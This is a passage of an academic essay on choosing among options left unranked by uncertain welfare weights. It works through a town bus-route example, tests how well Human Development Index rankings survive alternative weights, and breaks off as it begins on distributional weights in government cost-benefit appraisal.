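People who compare the welfare of humans and other animals have argued at length about whether to fix the value of human welfare or that of animal welfare. They call this the two envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which similar reasoning seems to show that a person should always swap one sealed envelope of money for another. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* defends fixing the value of human welfare, because we understand the value of welfare through our own experiences, which we value directly. It acknowledges that this tends to give animals more priority than fixing the value of animal welfare would. The argument is plausible when everyone doing the calculation is human, but it doesn't settle whose weight to fix when comparing two neighbours, because Ines and Karl could each use it to fix their own.

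Brian Tomasik is more pessimistic about cases that involve several moral theories. According to *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, he thinks two theories have no common unit because the numbers in each describe only the trade-offs that theory approves. The Moral Weights Project, which compares the welfare of different species, avoids this version of the problem because it does not average across moral theories. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* recommends tabulating the results under each credible theory, but says a single multiplier is safe for someone who thinks a human life has much the same value under all of them.

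For the bus route, the official can reasonably average if her doubt is about a fact, the state of Karl's knee, and she can say what stays constant. If her doubt is about a value, how much priority an older person should have, probabilities alone are not enough, and she does better to report the verdict for each weight.

### Telling which kind of gap it is

People cannot tell that a gap is final from how it feels. Ashraf has thought for a long time and still cannot rank his options, but the same can be true of someone who is about to notice a decisive argument. Disagreement between experts is not much better evidence of a final gap, because the experts may all lack the same fact.

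It is easier to show that a gap is tentative than that it is final. Sen notes that we may know in advance that a gap is tentative, when we can name a kind of information that would close it. An official can test for this by listing what an inquiry might find and working out the ranking in each case. Suppose a medical report could show that a point for Karl counts at least as much as a point for Ines. That finding would make leaving the bus route alone the better option, so the report may be worth its price. If the pair would stay unranked under every possible finding, the official can save the money. The gap might still not be final, because an inquiry she has not thought of could close it.

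If a gap that officials declared final later closes, they were not necessarily wrong, because they may have picked a welfare weight only because they were tired of arguing. One check is to give the new evidence to several fresh panels without telling them what anyone else decided. If nearly all of these panels rank the options the same way, and panels without the evidence do not, the gap was probably provisional. If every panel reaches a verdict but they split evenly between the options, they are more likely to be choosing a ranking than discovering one.

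Evidence that a gap is final has to be less direct than evidence that it is provisional. It is stronger if the judges agree on all the relevant facts, have answered each other's arguments, and give the same range of weights when they return to the question months later. It is weaker if the range has kept shrinking with further research. Even when the evidence is strongest, an official should call a gap final only until somebody finds a reason to reopen it.

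Mistakes in either direction do harm. If the town wrongly treats a gap as final, it may stop looking for a fact that would have shown Karl's walk to be painful. If it wrongly treats a gap as provisional, it may order one study after another while the old route stays in place. Sen calls it an evasion to recommend more research when the decision is due now.

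## Choosing among options left unranked

When a decision is due and the leading bus plans are unranked, the town still has to choose, since keeping the old timetable is also a choice. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. They can use the intersection ranking to reject some options, but they need a further rule to choose among the rest.

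### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but if a ranking has gaps, a maximal option may not be optimal. Buridan's ass could not rank its two haystacks against each other, so it had no optimal option. Both haystacks were maximal, but starving was not, since eating from either would have been better. Sen's rule is to choose any maximal option, so the ass should have eaten from one of the haystacks without first ranking them.

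A finite list always contains a maximal option. We can start anywhere on the list and keep moving to a better option for as long as there is one. The intersection ranking is transitive, so these moves never lead back to an option we have left, and they must end at one that nothing beats. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, also proves that if a transitive ranking has any optimal options, they are exactly the maximal ones. Sen's rule therefore gives the usual advice when there is a best option. (Bradley writes about people with a set of probabilities instead of a set of weights, but the arithmetic is the same, because an expected value is also a weighted sum.)

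*Optimization and Beyond* objects that Sen's rule makes some terrible choices look too easy. In Sophie's Choice, a guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother that only one of her two children will live and she must choose which. Intuitively, the two options are unranked, so both are maximal and, by Sen's rule, she is justified in choosing either. But the paper defines a hard choice as one with no justified option, and treats hers as a clear example.

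The paper supports this objection with a proof. Its further premise is that if choosing from a list is not hard, and choosing between a new option and whatever we would pick from the list is not hard either, then adding the new option to the list cannot make the choice hard. Under Sen's rule, no choice between two options is hard, because at least one of them is maximal. Adding options one at a time extends this to every finite list, so anyone who accepts the premise and believes in hard choices must reject Sen's rule.

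For a transitive ranking, the proof adds little, since every finite list has a maximal option anyway. The disagreement is about whether a choice can be justified and still be terrible. Sen can reply that Sophie could name either child without being irrational, and that her situation is terrible because she has no other options. Telling an official with a deadline that nothing she can do is justified would also not help her. But the objection does show how little it takes for an option to be maximal. Bradley uses the rule only to reject options, and does not take it as an endorsement of those that remain.

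### Three plans for an evening bus

Suppose the town can pay for one evening bus. The bus can run down Ines's street (x), run down Karl's street (y), or stop at a roundabout between them (z). On the reference scale, x gives Ines 4 points and Karl none, y gives Karl 4 and Ines none, and z gives each of them 1.5. The two weights add up to 1, and the officials agree only that Ines's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. This is the same range as before, with Karl's weight between half and twice hers.

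An option's regret under a given weighting is the best available score minus the option's own score. The table also includes a fair coin toss between x and y, which gives each person an expected welfare of 2.

| Option | Score, Ines's share 1/3 | Score, share 1/2 | Score, share 2/3 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: Ines's street | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| y: Karl's street | 2.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
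| z: roundabout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Coin toss between x and y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

The first three plans are unranked against each other. The roundabout beats x when Ines's share is below 3/8, and it beats y when her share is above 5/8. But it is never the best of the three, because either x or y always scores at least 2. The next table shows what six rules permit, first without the coin toss and then with it.

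| Rule | From x, y and z | With the coin toss added |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option | x, y or z | x, y or the toss |
| Only options that are sometimes best | x or y | x, y or the toss |
| Highest worst-case score | z | The toss |
| Smallest worst-case regret | z | The toss |
| Equal weights | x or y | x, y or the toss |
| Keep the present plan unless another is better | Whichever is in place | The toss replaces z, but not x or y |

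### Must a choice be best under some weighting?

Levi's rule permits only sometimes-best options, so it excludes the roundabout. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, illustrates the rule with two leaders who must act together in a war. George wants to stay, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. Each leader's scores run from 0 for his least preferred option to 1 for his favourite. If both give the phased withdrawal less than 0.5, Levi calls it "second worst". No weighted average of their scores can then make it the best option, so the rule does not permit them to choose it.

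In the bus example, the two extreme weightings correspond to the two leaders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the roundabout scores only 0.125 under each. An official who held either extreme weighting would rather toss a coin between x and y than accept the roundabout, so it is a poor choice even for people willing to compromise.

Levi also claims that an intermediate option is always permitted if it is not second worst, but this is not quite right. An option that gets 0.6 from one leader and 0.1 from the other is not second worst by his definition, but no average of their views makes it best. For some average to make it best, the two scores must add up to at least 1. A roundabout worth 2.2 points to each person would meet this condition, scoring 0.65 from each extreme, and would be the best plan at equal weights.

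Bradley prefers Sen's rule, partly because Levi's permits z against x alone and against y alone, but not when both are available. Bradley thinks that if a diner would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, steak should remain acceptable when all three are on the menu. Levi accepts that whether an option is permitted depends on which others are available. Levi's position seems stronger here, because no single view about the weights supports choosing z over both x and y. Choosing z over x requires Ines's share to be below 3/8, and choosing it over y requires her share to be above 5/8.

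Much of the appeal of Levi's rule depends on its treating averages of permissible weightings as permissible. Suppose Ines's share is either 1/3 or 2/3, depending on an unknown medical fact. In either case, x or y would score 2.67, so a roundabout worth 2.2 to each person would not be best. But if the two cases are equally likely, x and y each have an expected score of only 2, so the roundabout is the sensible choice, even though the official knows that another plan would turn out better. Levi's rule permits the roundabout because it is best at a share of 1/2, the average of the two possible shares. Permitting it is reasonable if scores under the two weightings are in a common unit.

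### Preparing for the worst weighting

Both worst-case rules choose the roundabout. A defender of the first rule can say that the roundabout scores 1.5 whatever the right weights are, while either street could score as little as 1.33. A defender of the regret rule can say that the roundabout never falls more than 1.17 short of the best plan, while either street could fall 1.33 short.

Both rules complete the ranking by replacing each option's range of scores with a single number. This requires comparing scores under different weightings, which the intersection ranking never does. The officials have agreed only on the ratio between the weights, so they could also fix either person's weight at 1 and let the other's vary from 0.5 to 2.

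| How the weights are scaled | Lowest scores of x, y, z | Choice by worst-case score | Largest regrets of x, y, z | Choice by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 1 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.5 | z | 1.33, 1.33, 1.17 | z |
| Ines's weight fixed at 1 | 4, 2, 2.25 | x | 4, 2, 3.5 | y |
| Karl's weight fixed at 1 | 2, 4, 2.25 | y | 2, 4, 3.5 | x |

The people, the buses and the permitted ratios are the same in every row, but each rule can lead to any of the three plans, depending on the scaling. Anyone who uses a worst-case rule therefore needs to justify the scaling, as does anyone who averages over uncertain weights. Sen's and Levi's rules require no such justification, because multiplying all the scores under one weighting by the same number does not change their order.

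Like the minimum rule for people with gaps in their preferences, the worst-case score depends on how well off people are. If Ines has 3 points without the evening bus and Karl has none, and the officials include these points, the lowest scores are 2.33 for x, 3.33 for y and 2.5 for z, so y wins. Regret doesn't change, because the 3 points cancel when we subtract one plan's score from another's.

The regret rule has a different problem, because under it the choice between two plans can depend on whether a third is available. If the only plans are x and z, the largest regret is 0.17 for x and 1.17 for z, so the town should choose x. If the only plans are y and z, it should choose y. But when all three are available, it should choose z. Ines could reasonably ask why the town would run the bus down her street if Karl's street were closed, but will send it to the roundabout because his street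 is open. Bradley finds the same pattern in a betting example.

Worst-case scores can also miss an improvement that every weighting supports. A plan that gives Ines nothing and Karl 5 has the same lowest score, 1.67, as one that gives them 1 and 3. Both plans score lowest when Ines's share is 2/3. At every other permitted share the first plan scores higher, so the intersection ranking places it above the second, but the worst-case rule treats the two as equally good. To fix this, Bradley considers discarding all options that are not maximal before applying the rule.

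This repair does not help with options that only just escape rejection. If the roundabout were worth 1.34 to each person, it would beat x only when Ines's share was below 0.335, and y only when her share was above 0.665. It would still be maximal, and both worst-case rules would still choose it. Caution about the weights seems a poor reason to accept a plan that is so much worse under almost all of them.

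Bradley also discusses Levi's suggestion to use worst-case scores only to break ties between sometimes-best options. If the choice is between x and z, both are sometimes best, and z has the better worst-case score. If y is added, z is no longer sometimes best, and x ties with y. An official could then choose x instead of z only because y was available, even though she also rejected y.

### Drawing lots

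Both Ines and Karl have better prospects under the coin toss than under the roundabout, so every weighting favours the toss. If the town is willing to toss a coin, the roundabout is no longer maximal. More generally, if an option is not best under any weighting, and the weight set includes its edges and all mixtures, some lottery over the other options beats it under every weighting. As Bradley reports, the rules proposed by Sen and Levi therefore permit the same options once all lotteries are available. The choice between the two rules matters only when the town cannot or will not draw lots.

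It may seem odd that the toss is better than the roundabout when neither of its possible outcomes is better than the roundabout. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use this kind of case to argue against incomparability. They show that, with some plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes two principles incompatible. The first is negative dominance, under which one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The second is a weak Pareto principle for prospects, under which a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

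Sen's ranking, extended to lotteries through expected welfare, satisfies the Pareto principle but violates negative dominance. The violation is easy to accept if the officials don't know the right weights. Whatever those weights are, either x or y is better than the roundabout, z, although the officials cannot tell which. The violation is harder to accept if no further fact would settle the ranking. The toss is then better than z even though neither x nor y is.

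There is also a case for drawing lots between x and y, although the draw is unranked against both. Sen observes that people can have preferences about how a choice is made, including by whom. An official who must treat the two neighbours alike may prefer a draw to choosing Ines's street herself, even if the bus ends up there either way. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that random devices also have a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack. This benefit may help the official, but it does little to justify to Karl why he lost the bus.

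A critic may object that although each person's expected welfare is 2, one of them will get nothing. This is a fair reason to prefer the roundabout, but it is unrelated to uncertainty about the weights. Someone who minds the inequality should use a criterion that gives priority to worse-off people.

### A middle weighting, a further criterion or a vote

Officials can also use a weighting from the middle of the range. This gives a complete ranking, and the option with the highest score is always maximal. At equal weights, x and y tie and z loses. But the midpoint of a ratio, like its average, depends on whose weight is fixed. Fixing Ines's weight favours y, while fixing Karl's favours x. The midpoint of their shares avoids this problem when there are only two people. Officials should still report the gap.

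Alternatively, they can use a criterion that the welfare numbers leave out, such as how soon each service could start. They should first discard every option that is not maximal, because applying the criterion pair by pair can produce a cycle. Suppose the town could add a bench at the roundabout, which would make that plan worth 1.6 to each person. The plan is better with the bench than without it, and both versions are unranked against x. If the plain version could start first, x second and the version with the bench last, then the plain version beats x and x beats the version with the bench on start date, but the version with the bench beats the plain one on welfare. If the officials discard the plain version first, they choose x over the version with the bench because x can start sooner.

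Voting also adds a criterion. Ines and Karl would each vote for their own street, so a vote between them would end in a tie. A vote of the whole town would settle the matter, but it would count people equally however much they stood to gain or lose, which the weights were meant to correct. The better argument for a vote is that the people who must live with the decision have a right to make it. That argument is strongest when the options are unranked because people disagree about values, and weakest when one measurement would be enough to rank them.

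### Keeping things as they are

Under a status quo rule, the town changes its plan only if the new one is better in the intersection ranking. This saves the cost of switching back and forth between unranked plans and protects people who have organised their lives around the present service. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok studied choices that favour the status quo in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005).

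But keeping the present plan favours whoever benefits from it. If the evening bus already runs down Ines's street, neither y nor z is better than x, so she keeps 4 points and Karl keeps none. If it runs down Karl's street, the result is the reverse. Under the earlier test for a ratio bound, a bound of 2 means that a change goes ahead only if its gains are at least twice its losses, so the rule counts each point one person would lose as much as two points another would gain. An official should have to defend this weighting when it comes from a default just as much as if she had proposed it openly.

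Disruption can justify some of the advantage, but the officials can count it directly in the welfare numbers. If Ines has taken an evening job because of the bus, her loss from y is larger than 4. The officials need a separate reason to double that loss as well. They also need to decide what the status quo is. If there is no evening bus yet, all three plans are better than the present, and the rule does not help the town choose among them.

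### Ending up worse off after several choices

Suppose the bus stops at the roundabout, where there is a bench, and Ines and Karl have 1.6 points each. The next year, the town can move the stop to Ines's street. The two plans are unranked, so Sen's rule permits the move. A year later, the town can move the stop back to the roundabout, but the bench is gone. These two plans are also unranked, so Sen's rule permits this move too. Ines and Karl now have 1.5 points each, so both are worse off than at the start. Levi's rule also permits both moves, because in each pair, each plan is best under some of the weights. Broome's argument about vagueness relied on a similar sequence.

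Tossing a new coin before each move does not solve the problem, because the town still has a one-in-four chance of making both moves. Danan (2010) shows in *Randomization vs. selection* that a person who systematically randomises between options they cannot compare may make a chain of decisions that loses money, and that deliberately selecting one of the options can avoid the loss. The earlier toss between x and y was different because the town tossed once and kept to the result.

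The worst-case score rules out this sequence, since 1.6 is higher than the lowest score for Ines's street. But a town that uses this score may not keep to the result of a coin toss. Before the toss, the town prefers tossing, with a score of 2, to the plain roundabout, with 1.5. Once a street has been picked, its lowest score is 1.33, so the town prefers the roundabout. If the town can change its mind, it always ends up with the roundabout, which gives both people worse prospects than the toss did. The cause is the violation of independence described earlier. Bradley notes that such violations also lead people to pay to avoid free information.

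A single fixed weighting prevents these losses because each move must raise the same score. The status quo rule also prevents them, since it permits only moves to something better, but it preserves the advantage of whoever benefits at the start. Planning ahead works if the town can foresee its options. The town can then rule out moving to Ines's street and then back to the plain roundabout, because that plan is worse than staying put. But it must keep to its decision in the second year, when the two remaining plans look unranked, and it cannot plan for options that nobody has thought of yet.

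Another remedy is to refuse any option that is worse than one the town has already passed up. After giving up the roundabout with the bench, the town could not choose the plain roundabout, so it would leave the bus on Ines's street. This prevents the loss without settling the weights, but it has three costs:

- The town has to keep a record of every option it turns down, including those that earlier councils turned down.
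- Two towns with the same people and the same present options may have to choose differently. A town that never had the bench may choose the plain roundabout, while a town that gave it up may not, although neither can have the bench now.
- The rule needs an exception. If the road on Ines's street closes and every remaining plan is worse than the roundabout with the bench, the town must still be able to choose one of them.

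The second drawback is the most serious, because Karl could lose the roundabout over a mistake that can no longer be corrected. It makes more sense to treat the refusal as a presumption. If officials want to choose something worse than an option they passed up, they should explain what has changed since then or admit that the earlier choice was a mistake.

The town could instead treat each choice as evidence of its values and narrow the weight set to match. Moving from the roundabout with the bench to Ines's street was right only if Ines's share is at least 0.4, so the officials could discard all lower shares. Ines's street would then score at least 1.6, and the plain roundabout would definitely be worse. But the narrower set would also affect other decisions. Suppose a later plan gives Ines 1 point and costs Karl 0.6. Under the original set, Karl's weight could be twice hers, so the plan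 would have been unranked. Under the narrower set, his weight can be at most 1.5 times hers, so the plan counts as an improvement. Karl would then lose because of an earlier choice, even though the officials made it without deciding how much his welfare should count.

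## Testing whether an index ranking survives other weights

Many published rankings of countries weigh dimensions of life, such as health and income, with the same arithmetic a town uses to weigh people against each other when choosing between bus plans. The best known is based on the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990.

The HDI combines health (life expectancy), education (schooling) and the standard of living (national income per person). The programme converts each to a score between 0 and 1. Until 2009 the index was the ordinary average of the three scores. Since 2010 it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

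The three dimensions have always had equal weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, recount the dispute over this choice. Hopkins remarked in 1991 that the programme had in effect applied Occam's razor by choosing the simplest weights because they would attract the least disagreement. Kelley argued the same year for more weight on income, since money lets people choose among other good things, but he conceded that any set of weights is hard to justify. Twenty years later, Ravallion pointed out that the weights had never changed and found it hard to believe that the first guess had been right.

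### Weighing dimensions instead of people

We can apply Sen's method to an index by weighting dimensions instead of people. If we allow every weighting, one country ranks at least as high as another only when it scores at least as high in every dimension. This resembles the Pareto ranking, but it doesn't mean that everyone in the first country is better off, because the scores are national averages and a country with higher scores may still have more destitute people.

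The reasons for choosing weights also differ. Equal weights for Ines and Karl can rest on the principle that everyone's welfare counts the same. That principle doesn't apply to health and income, which matter only for what they do for people. An official who gives income a weight of zero may be mistaken about what people need, but she isn't being unfair to income in the way she would be unfair to Karl if she gave his welfare a weight of zero.

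### Mixing the official weights with others

An analyst may trust the official weights to some extent without being certain of them. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, model this by mixing the official weights, w⁰, with arbitrary ones, w. Each permitted weighting has the form

(1 − ε)w⁰ + εw,

where w can be any non-negative weights that add up to 1. When ε is 0, only the official weights are left. When ε is 1, every weighting is permitted.

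To test a pair of countries, subtract the lower-ranked country's score from the higher-ranked one's in each dimension. Let D be the average of these gaps under the official weights, and let m be the smallest gap. If m is zero or more, the leader is at least level in every dimension and no weights can reverse the order. If m is negative, the arbitrary weights do the most damage when they all fall on that dimension. The lead then shrinks to (1 − ε)D + εm. This is zero or more as long as D ≥ ε(D − m), so the ranking survives up to

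ε = D/(D − m).

Suppose the gaps between two countries on three dimensions are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.06. With equal weights, the weighted gap D is 0.03, so the ranking survives if up to 0.03/0.09 = 1/3 of each weight is reassigned. If the full 1/3 of each goes to the third dimension, that dimension has a weight of 5/9, the other two have 2/9 each, and the countries are level.

Two pairs with the same official lead can give very different results, as the 2004 HDI shows.

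| Pair | Official lead | Smallest gap | Survives up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | +0.003 (health) | ε = 1 |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | −0.031 (standard of living) | ε = 0.28 |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | −0.037 (health) | ε = 0.14 |

Foster and colleagues also prove that any partial ranking of countries comes from some set of weights if it meets four conditions. It must be reflexive and transitive, rank one country above another if it scores higher in every dimension, have no jumps as scores change, and stay the same when we mix both countries' scores with a third country's in the same proportions.

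ε is hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions. In an index with three equally weighted dimensions, an ε of 0.25 lets each weight run from 1/4 to 1/2, so one dimension can count for at most twice as much as another. With ten equally weighted dimensions, the same ε lets each weight run from 0.075 to 0.325, so one dimension can count for more than four times as much as another.

The mixing test can also be more lenient than a ratio bound, because only one dimension can have the highest permitted weight at a time. If the gaps are 0.10, −0.03 and −0.04, the ranking survives up to an ε of 0.2, where the third dimension's weight can be 1.75 times each of the others. But a ratio bound of 1.5 already leaves the pair unranked, because it lets both dimensions with negative gaps have the high weight at once.

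Seth and McGillivray object that analysts have no good way to decide how confident to be in the official weights. They would rather people agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each dimension, then checked the extreme weightings, as in Sen's method. Limits are easier to discuss than confidence, since a minister can say whether health should ever count for more than half. The limits also restrict each other. For example, if none of three dimensions may have a weight above 0.4, each must have at least 0.2.

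Officials can also fix some of the weights. When Mexico designed its official poverty measure, it gave half of the total weight to income. An analyst who accepts that decision can vary only how the other half is divided.

### What changes with a geometric mean

A geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum without changing the order of the countries. The mixing test then works as before, except that it uses gaps between the logarithms of the scores.

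The result now depends on how high the scores are. Both pairs of countries in the table have the same gaps as in the earlier example, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.06.

| Leader's scores | Other country's scores | Limit with an average | Limit with a geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.75, 0.54 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.84 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

A gap of 0.06 is a larger proportion of 0.60 than of 0.90, so the leader's weakness counts for more in the first pair. If a pair's ranking is the same under every weighting of the average, it is also the same under every weighting of the geometric mean, because logarithms preserve the order within each dimension.

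Testing other weights does not show whether a ranking would survive every change of formula. In *Aggregating the Human Development Index*, Natoli replaced the geometric mean with a method based on Condorcet's voting rule, which ignores the size of the gaps between countries, and found substantial changes in the 2020 ranking.

### How much of the ranking survives

Foster and colleagues tested the 2004 HDI ranking of 177 countries, when the index was still an ordinary average. About 70% of country pairs kept their order under every possible weighting, and about 92% did at an ε of 0.25.

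These shares make the ranking look steadier than it was, because they include pairs as far apart as Norway and Niger. Among the top ten countries, only 20 of the 45 pairs kept their order at an ε of 0.25, and none of the nine pairs of neighbours did. The most robust neighbours were Norway and Iceland, whose order held up to an ε of 0.195. Japan stayed ahead of the United States only up to 0.007. Raising one dimension's weight from 33.3% to 33.8%, and lowering the other two equally, would have tied them. Seth and McGillivray cite a similar finding by Zheng and Zheng that seven of the 45 top-ten pairs in the 2014 report kept their order under every weighting.

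Cherchye, Ooghe and Van Puyenbroeck (2005), in *Robust human development rankings*, let the scales and the formula vary too. Using 2002 data for 176 countries, they divided each country's figure in each dimension by a benchmark that could lie anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An extra year of life expectancy could therefore be worth from $27 to $214 of annual income per person. They then applied the generalized Lorenz test, which favours countries with balanced records, to each country's scores.

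About 74% of country pairs kept their HDI order under every permitted benchmark. In nearly all of these pairs, one country was ahead in every dimension, so the test added only about 4 percentage points to the share that comparing dimensions directly would settle. Cherchye and colleagues also tried a weaker test, which a pair passes if at least one benchmark supports its order and none supports the reverse. About 93% of pairs passed, but this test can produce cycles, so it may not yield a usable ranking.

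The Lorenz test treats the dimensions of an index as interchangeable once they are on a common scale. Treating people as interchangeable expresses impartiality, but treating health and income that way needs a separate defence, since a low score in one may be much worse than the same score in the other.

The results were also much weaker among similar countries: almost three quarters of the pairs failed the strict test for 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seth and McGillivray report that nearly 75% of all the 2002 comparisons were reversible, but in the 2005 paper that figure covers only the OECD countries. In the full sample, about 26% of pairs were unranked and almost none were reversed.

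The HDI's broad groups were more robust to changes in weights than its individual ranks. Under the strict test, countries in the high-development group ranked above those in the middle group in 85% of pairs and above those in the low group in all pairs. Within the high group, only 51% of pairs could be ranked. A change of weights therefore matters much less to a donor that uses the index to separate rich countries from poor ones than to a government that cites a two-place rise.

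Seth and McGillivray ask instead whether each country's progress survives other weights. They follow 123 countries from 1980 to 2013, allowing weights from 0.1 to 0.7 for health and for education, and from 0.05 to 0.8 for income. Under the current formula, 116 countries improved between 1980 and 1985, but only 82 did under all the permitted weights. Between 2000 and 2013 all 123 improved, 117 of them under all the weights. Only 36 countries improved under all the weights in each of the six periods studied. When a country did not, the reason was usually income, which fell in many countries while health and schooling kept improving.

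In *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, Permanyer (2012) offers another method for rankings with disputed weights. In a 2011 paper, he also started from the official weights and tested nearby weights.

### Why correlated dimensions make a ranking robust

The order of two countries survives every weighting only if the lower-ranked country doesn't score higher on any dimension. This is common if the dimensions are closely correlated, as health, schooling and income are. If they were unrelated, either country would be equally likely to score higher on each dimension, and the probability that the same country scored higher on all n would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

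The table compares this benchmark with the shares that Foster, McGillivray and Seth reported in a 2009 version of their paper. It includes the Index of Economic Freedom and three versions of the Environmental Performance Index, which group the same data into two, six or ten variables.

| Index and year of data | Dimensions | Pairs that survive every weighting | Share if dimensions were unrelated |
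|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% | 25% |
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance, 2007 | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance, 2007 | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental Performance, 2007 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Economic Freedom, 2007 | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The three versions of the environmental index give every country the same official score, so the share falls from 47.4% to 1.5% only because the data are split more finely. Comparing shares between indices with different numbers of dimensions is therefore misleading. Economic Freedom has a much lower share than the two-variable environmental index, but its dimensions agree far more often than they would by chance.

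Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, relate the share of robust pairs to Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. With two dimensions and no ties, tau is the share of pairs that both dimensions rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways, so the share of pairs whose order survives every weighting is (1 + tau)/2. For the two-variable environmental index, this formula gives a tau of about −0.05, so its two dimensions were almost unrelated.

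A high share means that the ranking depends less on the weights, but it can also mean that the dimensions carry much the same information. If health, education and income ranked all countries identically, no weights could change the order, but any one dimension would give the same ranking as all three. The weights matter most for countries that do well on some dimensions and badly on others, which are also the countries for which using several dimensions tells us most.

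### How the scales hide weights

How much a year of life counts against a dollar depends both on the weights and on how analysts convert years and dollars to scores. Suppose the first gap in the earlier example, 0.10, represents 6.5 years of life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. If the scale started at 40 instead, the same 6.5 years would be worth 0.144, so health would count for more although its weight would still be a third. With an ordinary average, the lead would grow from 0.03 to 0.045, and the ranking would hold for ε up to 0.43 instead of 0.33.

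With a geometric mean, the top of the scale no longer matters, as long as no country reaches it. Moving the top divides every country's health score by the same number, which leaves the order unchanged under any weights. But the bottom still matters, because a country with a life expectancy of 60 scores twice as high as one with 40 if the scale starts at 20, and three times as high if it starts at 30.

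The choice of income figures raises similar problems. In 2002 the programme used the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar counted for less in richer countries, while Cherchye and colleagues used income itself. Kula, Moyer and Panday (2025) examine the effect of such choices in *The Sensitivity of the Human Development Index to Assumptions about Income*.

Rescaling a dimension never changes the order of countries within it, so it cannot affect pairs in which one country is at least level with the other in every dimension. The figure of about 70% for 2004 therefore does not depend on where the scales start and end. The 92% figure does, because it is calculated on the official scales, with only the weights allowed to vary. An analyst who reports a result for an intermediate ε should test other scales too.

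### Robust rankings of the wrong things

A critic may object that the choice of weights matters less than the choice of dimensions. If an index leaves out political freedom, freedom has zero weight in every weighting tested, so the test cannot show whether including it would change the ranking. In 2004, Australia ranked above Sweden under any weights on the three official dimensions, but its leads were only 0.003, 0.011 and 0.005. If the index had included a fourth dimension in which Sweden scored 0.02 higher, equal weights would have put Sweden ahead.

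A ranking can also pass the test because of bad data. Cherchye and colleagues suspected that the 2002 income figure for Equatorial Guinea was about ten times too high. An error that large can make a country's position look more secure, because few sets of weights will offset it.

The test is still useful, although this objection is right about what it can establish. If the order of two countries depends on whether health has a weight of 33% or 34%, the index gives no good reason to call either more developed, even if it measures the right things. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for a ranking than failing is against it, because the dimensions and the data still need separate justification.

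### Partial rankings and rank intervals

An analyst can report which pairs of countries keep their order under all the permitted weights, or give each country a rank interval, from the best to the worst position it reaches under those weights. Intervals are easier to print in a league table, but two countries' intervals can overlap even when one always ranks above the other.

Suppose country A scores 0.6 on both health and income, B scores 0.5 on both, and C scores 0.9 on health and 0.2 on income. If the weight on health can range from 1/3 to 2/3, C's total ranges from 0.43 to 0.67, so C can come first or last. A's rank ranges from 1 to 2 and B's from 2 to 3. These ranges overlap at second place, even though A beats B under every weighting.

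Comparing pairs can also hide the fact that an option never comes first. In the evening bus example, the roundabout was unranked against both streets, so a table of pairs would suggest that it might come first. Its rank interval of 2 to 3 rules this out.

The pairs set limits on the intervals of possible ranks. At an ε of 0.25, three of the top ten countries in 2004 (Norway, Iceland and Australia) were definitely above Sweden, and none of the others was definitely below it. Sweden, officially fifth, could therefore rank no higher than fourth among these ten, but the pairs alone do not rule out tenth. Norway was definitely above all the others except Iceland, so its interval was 1 to 2.

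To find exact rank intervals, the analyst has to consider all the countries together under each weighting. A common shortcut is to draw thousands of weightings at random and report the range that contains, say, 90% of a country's ranks. This adds an assumption about how likely each weighting is, and a country may fall outside its interval under weights that someone has good reason to use. An analyst who uses this shortcut should say how she drew the weights and keep the table of pairs alongside the intervals, so that a government can check directly how it compares with one neighbour.

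## Distributional weights in government appraisal

Governments often rank projects by cost–benefit analysis, which expresses each person's gains and losses in money and adds them up. In the basic version, a pound counts the same whoever receives it, but this still implies a set of weights on people's interests. Suppose a faster bus would save Ines and Karl ten minutes each, and the time matters equally to both. Karl earns four times as much as Ines, so he would pay £8 for the saving and she would pay £2. Adding up these amounts counts his ten minutes four times as much as hers.

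Let v be the welfare that one extra pound brings a person. A gain of m pounds adds vm to that person's welfare, and multiplying vm by 1/v gives m. An unweighted sum of money is therefore a weighted sum of welfare in which each person's welfare weight is 1/v. If an extra pound adds less to the welfare of the rich, their v is lower and their weight is higher.

An unweighted sum can also hide a loss completely, because a pound taken from one person and given to another cancels out. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation in Washington, gives an example from 2019, when the US government proposed to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The official analysis listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the federal government.

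### Turning incomes into weights

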